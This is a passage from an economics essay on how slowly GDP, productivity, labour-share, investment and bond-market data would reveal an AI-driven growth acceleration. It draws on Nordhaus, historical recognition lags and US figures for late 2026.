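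Suppose an economy makes only computer programs and haircuts. Each takes an hour of work, people work 100 hours, and they want one program with every haircut, so they make 50 of each. AI then cuts the work needed to make a program by a factor of ten. The same 100 hours now yield 91 of each, and output rises by 82%. If AI instead cuts that work by a factor of 10,000, people make almost 100 of each, and output rises by about 100%. The second technology makes programs a thousand times faster than the first, but total output is only 10% higher. With either technology, haircuts take up more than 90% of the work, so further savings on programs add little to output.

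The result changes if people keep buying more programs as the price falls. Suppose they always spend half their money on each good. They still buy 50 haircuts, but they buy 500 programs in the first case and 500,000 in the second. Measured growth now depends on which prices the statisticians use.

| Prices used | Output if programs are 10 times cheaper (before = 1) | Output if programs are 10,000 times cheaper (before = 1) |
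|---|---|---|
| Prices before the change | 5.5 | 5,000 |
| Prices after the change | 1.8 | 2 |
| Chained prices | 3.2 | 100 |

Wentworth mainly discusses GDP at recent fixed prices (the middle row), where a thousandfold difference in technology nearly disappears. But in 1996 BEA switched to chaining, which in effect updates the prices every year and is now common elsewhere. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* noted that falling computer prices were one reason for the switch. With chained prices, a 1% rise in the number of programs adds half a percent to GDP as long as programs take half of all spending. A good that gets cheaper loses weight in GDP only if people spend a smaller share of their money on it.

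Wentworth thinks his conclusion holds over long periods and large changes even with chaining. The evidence on spending is mixed. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But information technology's share of spending rose as its prices fell.

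Another commenter on Wentworth's post defended giving cheap goods less weight, arguing that an extra transistor is worth less today, when most transistors help people watch videos, than in 1960, when they helped plan moon missions. This is a good reason to use GDP to measure how much better off people are, but not to use it as a warning about AI. A model that can break into a power grid becomes more dangerous when its price falls, because more people can afford it, even though each use counts for less in GDP.

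### Free services and work inside companies

GDP largely leaves out the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone gets legal advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, recorded spending falls by $300 until they spend the money on something else. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. If it sold for very little, it would add little to GDP and could ruin much of the healthcare industry, so the statistics might show a recession.

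So far the omitted benefits seem modest. Nordhaus gives the example of the phone camera, which cost the manufacturer about $20 and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. He roughly estimates the uncounted benefit at $25 billion in 2015, about a tenth of what consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

He also argues that most of the value of computing cannot stay hidden, because businesses buy most of it. If a badly measured internet service helps an airline fill its planes, the airline carries more passengers with the same staff and aircraft, and its measured productivity rises. In 2002 businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States and consumers 23%. The consumer part came to about 2.5% of GDP. Even if statisticians underestimated its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, total growth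 would be only about 0.25 points too low. (Nordhaus prints 0.025, apparently a slip.)

By the same argument, if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, industries that use them should have had unexplained gains in productivity. He checked American industries from 1987 to 2014 and found no broad acceleration in productivity. Only computer and electronics makers stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year.

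AI probably could not transform ordinary business without affecting GDP. An insurer that handles ten times as many claims with the same staff will eventually sell more insurance or charge less for it. Nordhaus also expects plenty of warning before growth accelerates sharply. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year only after capital's share of income has risen above 80%, and at the pace of recent decades the United States would not reach that share until about 2100. But that date assumes a slow trend continues, so it would be a poor guide if AI made capital's share rise faster.

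His argument about business use works only when a company sells something made with the technology. An AI company that uses its best systems for its own research may sell nothing extra for a year or more. National accounts count research as investment, but they generally value it by what it costs. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers one year and $1 billion the next on AI systems that do a hundred times as much research, the accounts show about the same investment. The accounts also value most government services by cost, so an army or intelligence agency could become far more capable with AI and add nothing to GDP beyond what it spent.

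## How long it takes to recognise an acceleration

Even after an effect of AI appears in GDP figures, economists have to tell it apart from a run of ordinary good years. Such judgments have often taken them a long time.

### The Industrial Revolution

The leading economists of the Industrial Revolution, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, did not notice it and denied that such a change was possible. As Wrigley explains in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, they reasoned that nearly everything people made came from the land, including the wool for cloth and the charcoal for smelting iron. Since the amount of land was fixed, they concluded that growth had to slow down eventually and that faster growth would only bring the slowdown sooner. All earlier experience supported this argument, but it stopped holding once coal supplied energy that did not have to be grown.

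By the 1830s, writers on the cotton industry, who were closer to the factories, knew that machines had transformed it within living memory. But nobody compiled figures for national output, and economic historians have since concluded that it grew more slowly than they once thought. *British Industrialization Before 1841* (Harley, 1982) cut the estimate of industrial growth around 1800 by about a third. Harley and Nicholas Crafts then argued that the whole economy had grown more slowly too, and later data support them. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) puts output growth in the first three decades of the 19th century at 1.6% a year, rather than the previously standard 2.7%. The estimate of labour productivity growth fell from 1.3% a year to 0.3%.

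| Period | Output growth per year | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Output grew faster after 1780, but mainly because people worked more hours in total. Productivity growth did not clearly rise until after 1830. Smith died in 1790 and Ricardo in 1823, so even perfect statistics would have given them little sign of an acceleration in productivity. New technology changed only a small part of the economy at first. Crafts estimates that steam power added at most about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

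The estimates are still changing. An early version of *When Did Growth Begin?* put English productivity growth after 1810 at 18% per decade. In a later version, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) put it at 5% per decade up to 1860, compared with 2% before 1800. Both versions show an acceleration at about the same time, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

### American productivity in the 1990s

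American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, when the country had modern statistics and hundreds of economists watching them. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the long-run forecasts that experts published at the time. The table shows forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and a survey of professional forecasters.

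| Forecast made early in | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The forecasts barely moved until 1999, then jumped in 2000, about four years after the acceleration began. The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognise. The CEA lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

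Poor data caused part of the delay in the 1990s. Statisticians first put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%, then revised it to 1.3% a year later and 2.5% a year after that. In early 1997, when the acceleration was already under way, the official figures showed productivity slowing. Late in 1999, statisticians also changed how they measured output, which raised measured growth for past years.

Better data might not have helped much, though. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduces the experts' forecasts. Each year, the rule moves the estimate of trend growth by 11.5% of the gap between the latest growth figure and the previous estimate. When they applied the rule to the revised data available in 2004, its estimate rose by only 0.1 percentage points from 1995 to 1999, and by 0.3 points from 1995 to 2001. A forecaster who followed this rule would have been slow to recognise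 the acceleration even with accurate figures, because the rule treats most of any one year's change as noise.

A better method might have been quicker. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich (2006) assume that the economy switches between a high-growth state, with trend productivity growth of 2.9%, and a low-growth state, with 1.3%. Their model estimates the probability of each state from productivity, wages and consumer spending together, since all three should follow the same trend in the long run. Using only the data available each August, it gives a clear signal of faster growth in 1998 and puts the probability close to 100% by 1999. They date the acceleration to around 1997, so the model took about two years to recognise it. According to Kahn and Rich, it took until the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing well despite the downturn, for most economists to accept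 that the change would last.

The extra data were essential because, as Kahn and Rich (2003) report in *Tracking the New Economy*, productivity figures alone are not enough to identify a change of state. They also designed the model after the acceleration, when they already knew that growth had shifted between a high and a low rate. A forecaster in 1996 would first have had to think of modelling growth as shifting between two such rates.

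The model did less well in its next test. In 2005 it began to signal a return to low growth, but the signal disappeared when statisticians revised wage growth upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the signal a false alarm and put the probability of the low-growth state below 5%. Yet *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) reports that productivity growth in American business fell from an average of 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–2015. The signal that the revision removed was probably correct.

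### National accelerations since 1950

Growth has also accelerated in many individual countries. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) identified 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992 in data on 110 countries, including China's in 1978 and one in the United States in 1961. To count, growth in output per person had to rise by at least two percentage points and stay at 3.5% or more for eight years. Output per person also had to end up above its earlier peak, which excluded simple recoveries. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting an acceleration in any decade, and the median rise in growth was four percentage points.

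These accelerations were common, but very hard to predict. Hausmann and colleagues tried to explain when they happened using changes in export and import prices, political upheavals and economic reforms. For the accelerations that happened, their model gave an average probability of only 10%, compared with 6.6% across the whole sample. Only about 15% of accelerations coincided with or followed a major economic liberalisation, and 18% of liberalisations led to an acceleration. Xu (2011) found in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* that even these weak results change with the choice of countries and measures.

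Later research describes accelerations better than it forecasts them. *Growth Accelerations Strategies* (Peruzzi and Terzi, 2018) found that many of the 135 accelerations it studied followed a deep recession and major policy changes, but the same conditions often occurred without an acceleration. *Takeoffs* (Aizenman and Spiegel, 2007) found that 54% of 241 periods of stagnation were followed by strong growth within ten years, so predicting strong growth from stagnation alone would have been right only about half the time.

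Researchers even disagree about investment, which should be one of the more useful early signs. Hausmann and colleagues found that investment tended to rise with growth, while Jones and Olken concluded in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* that it played a negligible role in accelerations.

Most of these countries were catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. An acceleration caused by AI should be less of a surprise, because people already know about AI and are watching it, but it would still be hard to confirm. By Hausmann and colleagues' definition, nobody can be sure an acceleration has started until eight years later, and many don't last much longer than that. Of the 69 cases with enough later data, 32 were followed by a decade in which growth averaged less than 2% a year.

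### How large a rise has to be to stand out

A simple formula shows why recognition takes so long. Suppose growth varies around a steady average, with a typical deviation of σ percentage points in any one year. The average then rises by Δ points and stays there. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so an average taken over n years has a typical error of σ/√n. Statisticians usually take a change seriously once it is about twice its typical error. Setting Δ equal to 2σ/√n and solving for n gives

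**years needed ≈ (2σ / Δ)²**

In the revised productivity figures that Edge and colleagues list for 1990 to 2003, σ is 1.3 points. This is slightly too high because it counts the acceleration of the 1990s as noise. Using separate averages for the years before and after 1996 lowers σ to 1.1. But those were fairly calm years. Kahn and Rich report a quarterly σ of nearly 4 points, at annual rates, since 1947. If quarters vary independently, averaging four of them halves the noise, which gives a yearly σ of about 2.

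| Rise in growth | Time needed if σ is 1.3 | Time needed if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 27 years | 64 years |
| 1 point | 7 years | 16 years |
| 2 points | 1.7 years | 4 years |
| 5 points | 3 months | 8 months |

Large changes in growth therefore show up in official statistics sooner than small ones. If σ was 1.3, the American acceleration of about 1.5 percentage points in the 1990s should have taken three years to stand out, and forecasters took about four to recognise it. In the modest Anthropic scenario described earlier, AI raises growth from 2% to 2.4%, which would take about 42 years to confirm. A government would lose little by missing a change that small, unless it was the beginning of a larger one.

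The formula assumes that each year's deviation is independent of the last, that economists know the old average exactly, and that they know when the change began. In practice none of this holds, and the wait is usually longer. For a one-point rise, the formula gives seven years. That becomes about twelve if 30% of each year's deviation carries over into the next, or ten if economists have to estimate the old average from 20 years of data. Even when all the assumptions hold, the measured rise has only about an even chance of passing the test by the date the formula gives, because random variation is as likely to make the rise look smaller as larger.

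An acceleration may build up gradually. If growth rises by c points a year, the change takes roughly (4σ/c)^(2/3) years to stand out. With σ at 1.3, a rise of one point a year takes three years to stand out, by which time growth is three points higher. A rise of three points a year takes about 17 months. In the two-part economy described earlier, where growth runs at 5%, 9%, 18% and 42% in successive years, the change stands out during the second year, only about a year before growth reaches 18% and about two years before it reaches 42%.

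Experts could be slower than the formula if they keep the habits that worked in the past. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 7% and stays there. The rule that matched forecasts in the 1990s would put trend growth at 2.6% after one year, 3.1% after two and 3.5% after three. The rule suits an economy whose trend moves by only about 0.15 points in a typical year, so it makes almost no allowance for a five-point jump. Forecasters would presumably abandon it eventually, but they would probably check first for measurement errors, a rebound from a recession or a temporary investment boom.

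### Late, revised and missing figures

The formula also assumes that accurate figures are available immediately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally publishes American job numbers within about a week of the end of the month. The first GDP estimate takes about a month. Productivity figures usually follow a week or so later, and any errors in output or hours worked carry over into them.

These delays matter little for a small change that takes seven years to confirm, but they matter more for a five-point rise. With σ at 2, the evidence takes about three quarters to build up, and the third quarter's GDP figure arrives in the tenth month. This is close to the nine months assumed in the first invented case at the start, where the policy still came too late.

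BEA's first estimates of quarterly growth differ from its latest ones by a little over a percentage point on average. Random revisions of that size would lengthen the time needed to recognise an acceleration by only about a seventh, because the ordinary noise in quarterly figures is much larger. The revisions of the 1990s were a bigger problem because the early estimates were too low for several years in a row, and averaging over more years does not remove an error that is consistently in the same direction.

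Errors can also be largest when the economy is changing fastest. In January 2009, BEA estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised this to 6.2%, and the current estimate is about 8.5%. President Obama signed the main stimulus law, worth $787 billion, ten days before the second estimate came out. Policymakers could tell from the first figure that the economy was in serious trouble, but it was less than half the current estimate. In a rapid acceleration, early figures might similarly get the direction right but badly understate the speed.

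Job figures have the same weakness. In September 2025, BLS preliminarily estimated that it had overcounted jobs for March of that year by 911,000, or about 0.6%. If output and hours per job stay the same, removing those jobs raises measured productivity growth for the year by about 0.6 percentage points. That is more than the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to add in a year.

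Some data are never collected. The 2025 government shutdown only delayed the GDP figures, but BLS did not carry out its October survey of households. The survey asks people whether they were working in a particular week, so BLS could not reliably repeat it afterwards. As a result, the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in the monthly series since 1948. One missing month makes little difference to a trend that takes years to confirm, but in a fast transition governments might have only a few months of data to go on.

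### When adoption hides the gains

Productivity figures can also hide an acceleration while firms prepare to use the new technology. In the productivity J-curve described earlier, measured growth is too low when firms do more uncounted work, such as retraining, than they did the year before. If firms always spend 3% of their time on it, measured output is 3% too low but its growth rate is correct.

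Suppose AI raises true productivity growth from 2% to 3%. At the same time, the share of work that goes into uncounted investment rises by one percentage point a year for three years, stays level for two, and then falls back over the next three.

| Years | True growth | Change in uncounted share each year | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3% | +1 point | about 2% |
| 4–5 | 3% | none | 3% |
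| 6–8 | 3% | −1 point | about 4% |

The figures show nothing unusual for the first three years. A one-point rise normally takes seven years to stand out, and here those seven years start only after the first three, although the exaggerated growth in years 6 to 8 would shorten the wait. By then, the figures would make the acceleration look twice as large as it is.

The J-curve is much less able to hide a large acceleration than a small one. To cancel out a five-point rise in growth, firms would have to move another 5% of all work into uncounted investment every year. After three years, this would take up 15% of all working time, and managers would surely notice. So although the J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from flat productivity figures that AI has had no effect, it gives us little reason to think that AI could be transforming the whole economy unnoticed.

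### What faster private data can add

Companies often know what is happening before statisticians do. The payroll company ADP processes pay for more than 26 million American workers, about a fifth of private employment, and can estimate job changes within weeks. Banks and card companies see purchases within days. AI companies can count almost immediately how often customers use their systems and for what kinds of work.

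Payroll and card data can show a change a few weeks sooner than official job figures and a month or two sooner than GDP. This helps if the change is large enough to stand out within three quarters. It makes almost no difference for a one-point rise that takes seven years to detect, because weekly figures do not reduce the years of observation needed. Weekly figures are also noisier than monthly ones because of holidays, weather and the timing of paydays.

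Combining different kinds of data can save more time. Suppose economists average three equally noisy measures that follow the same trend. If the measures' errors are unrelated, the seven-year wait for a one-point rise falls to a little over two years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the wait is about four and a half years, and adding more such measures cannot reduce it below about three and a half. Errors usually are related, because a recession affects jobs, spending and output together. Some extra measures also don't help. Kahn and Rich tried adding share prices to their model because markets react quickly, but the prices were so volatile that they mostly made the model's estimates less stable.

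Private data also cover less of the economy. ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, so it has to adjust its figures to represent the rest. Card payments show a lot about spending in shops and restaurants, but little about rent, exports or business investment. Economists cannot distinguish automation from an ordinary recession using payrolls alone, because jobs fall in both. They also need to know whether output is rising or falling, and for that they still depend mainly on official statistics. They also need an occasional full count from those statistics to check whether a company's customers are still representative.

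Official surveys measure AI adoption poorly, and usage data from AI companies come closest to measuring it directly. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says that government statistics track AI adoption and its effects on jobs too slowly and in too little detail. It publishes an index of how people in different occupations use its Claude models, but accepts that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story". Use of Claude could double because more people were using AI or because customers had switched from a competitor. Anthropic therefore wants the law to require AI companies, itself included, to report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers. Combining reports from the main companies would solve the problem of customers switching between them, but would still leave out the use of models that firms download and run on their own computers.

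Usage is also a poor measure of value. A firm might run ten times as many AI tasks because they save it money, or because the price fell and employees are experimenting. Adoption data could give policymakers months or years of extra warning if they knew how much output a given amount of use normally produces. So far, they have only a few years of data for estimating this, and AI systems have changed greatly in that time.

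## What economic and financial indicators show in late 2026

An acceleration driven by machines should affect who earns the income, what firms invest in and how much capital costs, as well as output. In 2015, William Nordhaus turned this idea into a set of tests that he hoped would provide a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating.

### The scoreboard and the condition behind it

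The tests come from a model in which firms combine labour with information capital, meaning computers and software. Computing keeps getting cheaper relative to wages, and the outcome depends on how strongly firms respond, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper and firms use 1% more of it per worker, its share of their costs stays the same, but if they use 1.25% more, its share rises.

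If the elasticity stays above 1, information capital eventually accounts for nearly all production. Growth then rises without limit, because the economy can use its output to make more information capital. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually make almost no difference, because labour limits output. In Hanson's formula for combining two parts of an economy, the elasticity is 1/(1 − a), so it is above 1 when a is between 0 and 1. The Anthropic scenarios set a to −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5 and rules out this kind of acceleration by assumption.

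Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and technology that made capital 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of the chart. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The tests therefore measure whether machines are replacing labour across the economy. They were not designed to detect AI speeding up research inside a few companies.

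The 2015 version has seven tests, one about what consumers buy and six about production.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper | These goods lost a little of their share | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It declined slightly from 1949 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
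| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | They fell by about 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

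In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wages and added two others. One tested the elasticity itself and was inconclusive because the estimate was too close to 1. The other tested whether poor measurement was hiding productivity growth, and the result was negative. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus still concluded, tentatively, that an acceleration was not near, and wrote that the tests "can give early warning signs of its occurrence".

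### A straight line through a curve

Nordhaus expected capital's share of income to reach 80% only around 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at that level. The share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so the remaining 40 points would take 85 years. Nordhaus called such projections "clearly a primitive exercise" and allowed for an error of 20 years either way.

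We can rerun the model with the same elasticity and rate of technical progress, and also assume that people save 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital's share then takes 44 years to climb from 40% to 80%, compared with 56 years in a straight-line projection from the 40% mark. Over those 44 years, growth rises from 6% to more than 25% a year.

An error of 12 years is fairly small for a forecast of this kind. The larger problem is still that AI could make capital's share rise faster. If the yearly rise starts at 0.47 points and doubles every ten years, capital's share reaches 80% in 28 years, compared with 85 years at a constant rate. If the yearly rise doubles every five years, the share reaches 80% in 18 years. With a ten-year doubling, the share would rise by about seven points in the first decade, compared with five at a constant rate, and few people would see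 this as an emergency.

Current data show how unstable the method is. In nonfarm business, which leaves out farms, government and households, income other than labour compensation was 47.3% of output in the third quarter of 2026. If that share grows by 0.42 points a year, the trend Nordhaus found for this sector after 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2104. But it has risen by one point in the last two quarters, and at that pace it would reach 80% in 2043. Part of this rise may be due to revisions, since the figures come from different releases.

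The latest figures are also hard to reconcile with the model. In the rerun above, output is growing by about 8% a year when capital's share is 47%, but output in American nonfarm business grew by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Something other than the process Nordhaus described has probably caused most of the rise in capital's share so far.

### Productivity and wages

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is the main assessment by U.S. Federal Reserve staff. They find that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and they attribute the faster growth of recent years mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

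Most of this analysis dates from June 2026, before an unusually strong quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9%, up from a first estimate of 3.6% and the highest since 2020. Output rose at the same rate while hours did not change.

A single quarter like this is weak evidence. Productivity growth was 2.7 points above the 2.2% average since 1947, but given the quarterly variation Kahn and Rich reported, growth would be at least this high in about one quarter in four by chance. Productivity rose 2.4% over the whole year, revised from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

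That yearly figure is close to the 2.3% average since the end of 2019, so there is no sign of a new acceleration in 2026. Growth since 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but generative AI was not in wide use for the first three of those years. That increase is also hard to confirm, because by the formula in the previous section, a rise of 0.8 points takes about ten years to stand out from ordinary variation, and this one is less than seven years old.

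Productivity growth also varies widely between parts of the economy. Over the year, productivity rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. People could cite the first figure as evidence of an AI boom or the second as evidence against one, but neither isolates the effect of AI.

A survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why the totals look ordinary. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains at their firms were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, less from cutting costs. Statisticians can easily see that a firm has produced the same goods with fewer staff, but find it harder to value a better product.

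Wages clearly fail the test. Hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by only 0.7% over the year, far less than productivity. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) also describes this gap. Nordhaus compared pay with the price of what workers produce, which gives a somewhat different figure, but pay must also have grown by less than 2.4% on that measure because labour's share of output fell.

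In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share of income and wage growth rise together. Capital eventually gets nearly all the income, but total income grows so fast that workers also become rich. Slow wage growth alongside a rising capital share is therefore evidence against that kind of acceleration, but not against every kind. Nordhaus also considered a case in which information capital can fully replace unskilled workers, whose wages then fall along with the price of computing.

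### Two labour shares that should not be mixed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This measure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the same series at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026.

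The other figure, 49.6%, is the pay and benefits of employees only, as a share of all the income earned in the country, including in government and housing. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing the 52.7% from one quarter with the 49.6% from the next would wrongly suggest that the workers' share had collapsed.

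The Anthropic scenarios can also cause confusion because they start from a labour share of 60%, whereas the US figure is 52.7%. Most of that gap comes from a different definition, so only the change from the starting point is comparable. Comparing the levels would wrongly suggest that the United States had already gone beyond the substantial scenario for 2030, in which the labour share is 56.1%.

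AI cannot have started the decline in the labor share. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War until it began falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the last five years. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits have also reached a record share of income. AI could be adding to the older trend, but the labor share alone cannot show how much.

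### Building data centres and using AI

AI shows up most clearly in investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports first estimates for the third quarter of 2026, in which spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, software at 9.6% and business investment as a whole at 12.7%. Stronger investment was one of the main reasons the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3%.

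Data centres count towards GDP before anyone uses them, so growth from building them does not mean that AI is making the economy more productive. Imported equipment does not add to American GDP. If a company spends $100 billion and $60 billion of it goes on imported chips, GDP rises by only $40 billion.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the same company spends another $100 billion the next year, again with $60 billion on imports, it adds nothing to that year's growth, even though it builds just as much. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for a few years and then stop doing so without any change in what AI can do.

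*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates how much AI-related investment adds to GDP growth. It sums the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts imports. From 2025 to early 2026, the total added meaningfully to growth, but it varied greatly between quarters, and imports offset much of the investment's contribution whenever they rose sharply. The total also includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

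To look for effects of AI's use, Soto and colleagues sort industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group includes information, finance and professional services, and the least exposed includes construction, transport and hotels. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the difference has been fairly steady. If AI were already raising productivity a great deal, the gap should be widening. They conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase" and that AI has not yet displaced workers on a broad scale.

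The exposed industries could pull ahead for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison is still more informative than total productivity because a recession or an ordinary boom would affect all the groups to some extent.

Carollo and colleagues find that AI has also had small and mixed effects on jobs overall, with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms using AI are hiring fewer young workers rather than laying people off. If that is right, total layoffs would be a late signal, and unemployment among people in their early twenties would be a better one.

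Nordhaus expected the prices of capital goods to fall ever faster before an acceleration. Chips have become much cheaper for the computing power they provide, but Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, and together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Under Nordhaus's test, rising prices would be evidence against an acceleration, but Christiano expected chip production to expand fast enough to drive up the price of its inputs just before one.

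The capital stock test has a similar problem, because automation could move the ratio of capital to output in either direction. The ratio would rise if firms accumulated a lot of equipment before automation raised output much. It could later fall if machines did most of the work and each unit of capital produced far more. Researchers at Stanford left this test out of their scoreboard because they could not say whether a rise or a fall would be the warning.

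### A newer scoreboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators. Three are Nordhaus's, and the other nine include interest rates and energy use. The researchers estimate how each indicator behaved up to 2019, then simulate how far it might have moved since then by chance. They call a reading mild evidence of transformation if it is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and strong evidence if it is higher than 95%.

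| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

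The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six of the 12 readings are above neutral, compared with the two or three expected by chance. That count overstates the evidence for transformation, because several of the six overlap and the method assumes that any upward trend stopped in 2010. An indicator that kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, and both of the indicators rated strong are continuing an old trend.

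The supply-chain readings are neutral. They track what the other indicators miss, which is how much of a product's price ends up with owners of capital once payments are traced through every supplier. When a customer buys an electronic device, for example, part of the price goes to the workers who assembled it, part to those who made its chips, and so on back to the mines. The capital share would reach 100% if machines made more machines with no human work. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet of a self-sustaining loop in physical production.

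### What interest rates should show

Investors do not have to wait for official figures. If they expect rapid growth, their beliefs should affect prices today. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that the place to look is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. A standard formula for this is

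**real interest rate ≈ ρ + θ × g**

Here g is the growth people expect in their own spending, ρ is how impatient they are, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the real interest rate rises by eight percentage points. People who expected AI to kill them would also see little point in saving, so a high rate could mean that people expect either extreme prosperity or disaster.

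The Stanford researchers add that very productive machines should raise interest rates directly, because firms would pay more to borrow money for them. Nordhaus wrote the opposite in the 2017 draft, that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. That seems to be a mistake. Growth explodes in his own model because each unit of capital produces more and more, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of that output, so the return on capital should rise.

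The formula works well when everyone is certain about the future, but uncertainty makes the signal surprisingly weak. The table shows how much interest rates on inflation-protected bonds would rise if investors thought growth might jump from 2% to 20% a year and stay there, with θ set to 1.

| Probability investors give the jump | 10-year rate, if the jump is 3 years away | 30-year rate, if the jump is 10 years away |
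|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 50% | +4 points | +2 points |
| 100% | +11 points | +11 points |

A 10% probability has so little effect because it can reduce a bond's value by at most 10%. Even if repayment would be worthless after the jump, there is a 90% chance that it will keep its value. A 10% lower price adds about a third of a percentage point a year to the return on a 30-year bond. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely soon, but investors could still see a 10% chance of it, which a government might want to prepare for.

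### What bond markets have done

In a 2025 paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth was closer. In a simple model, the fall means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether good or bad.

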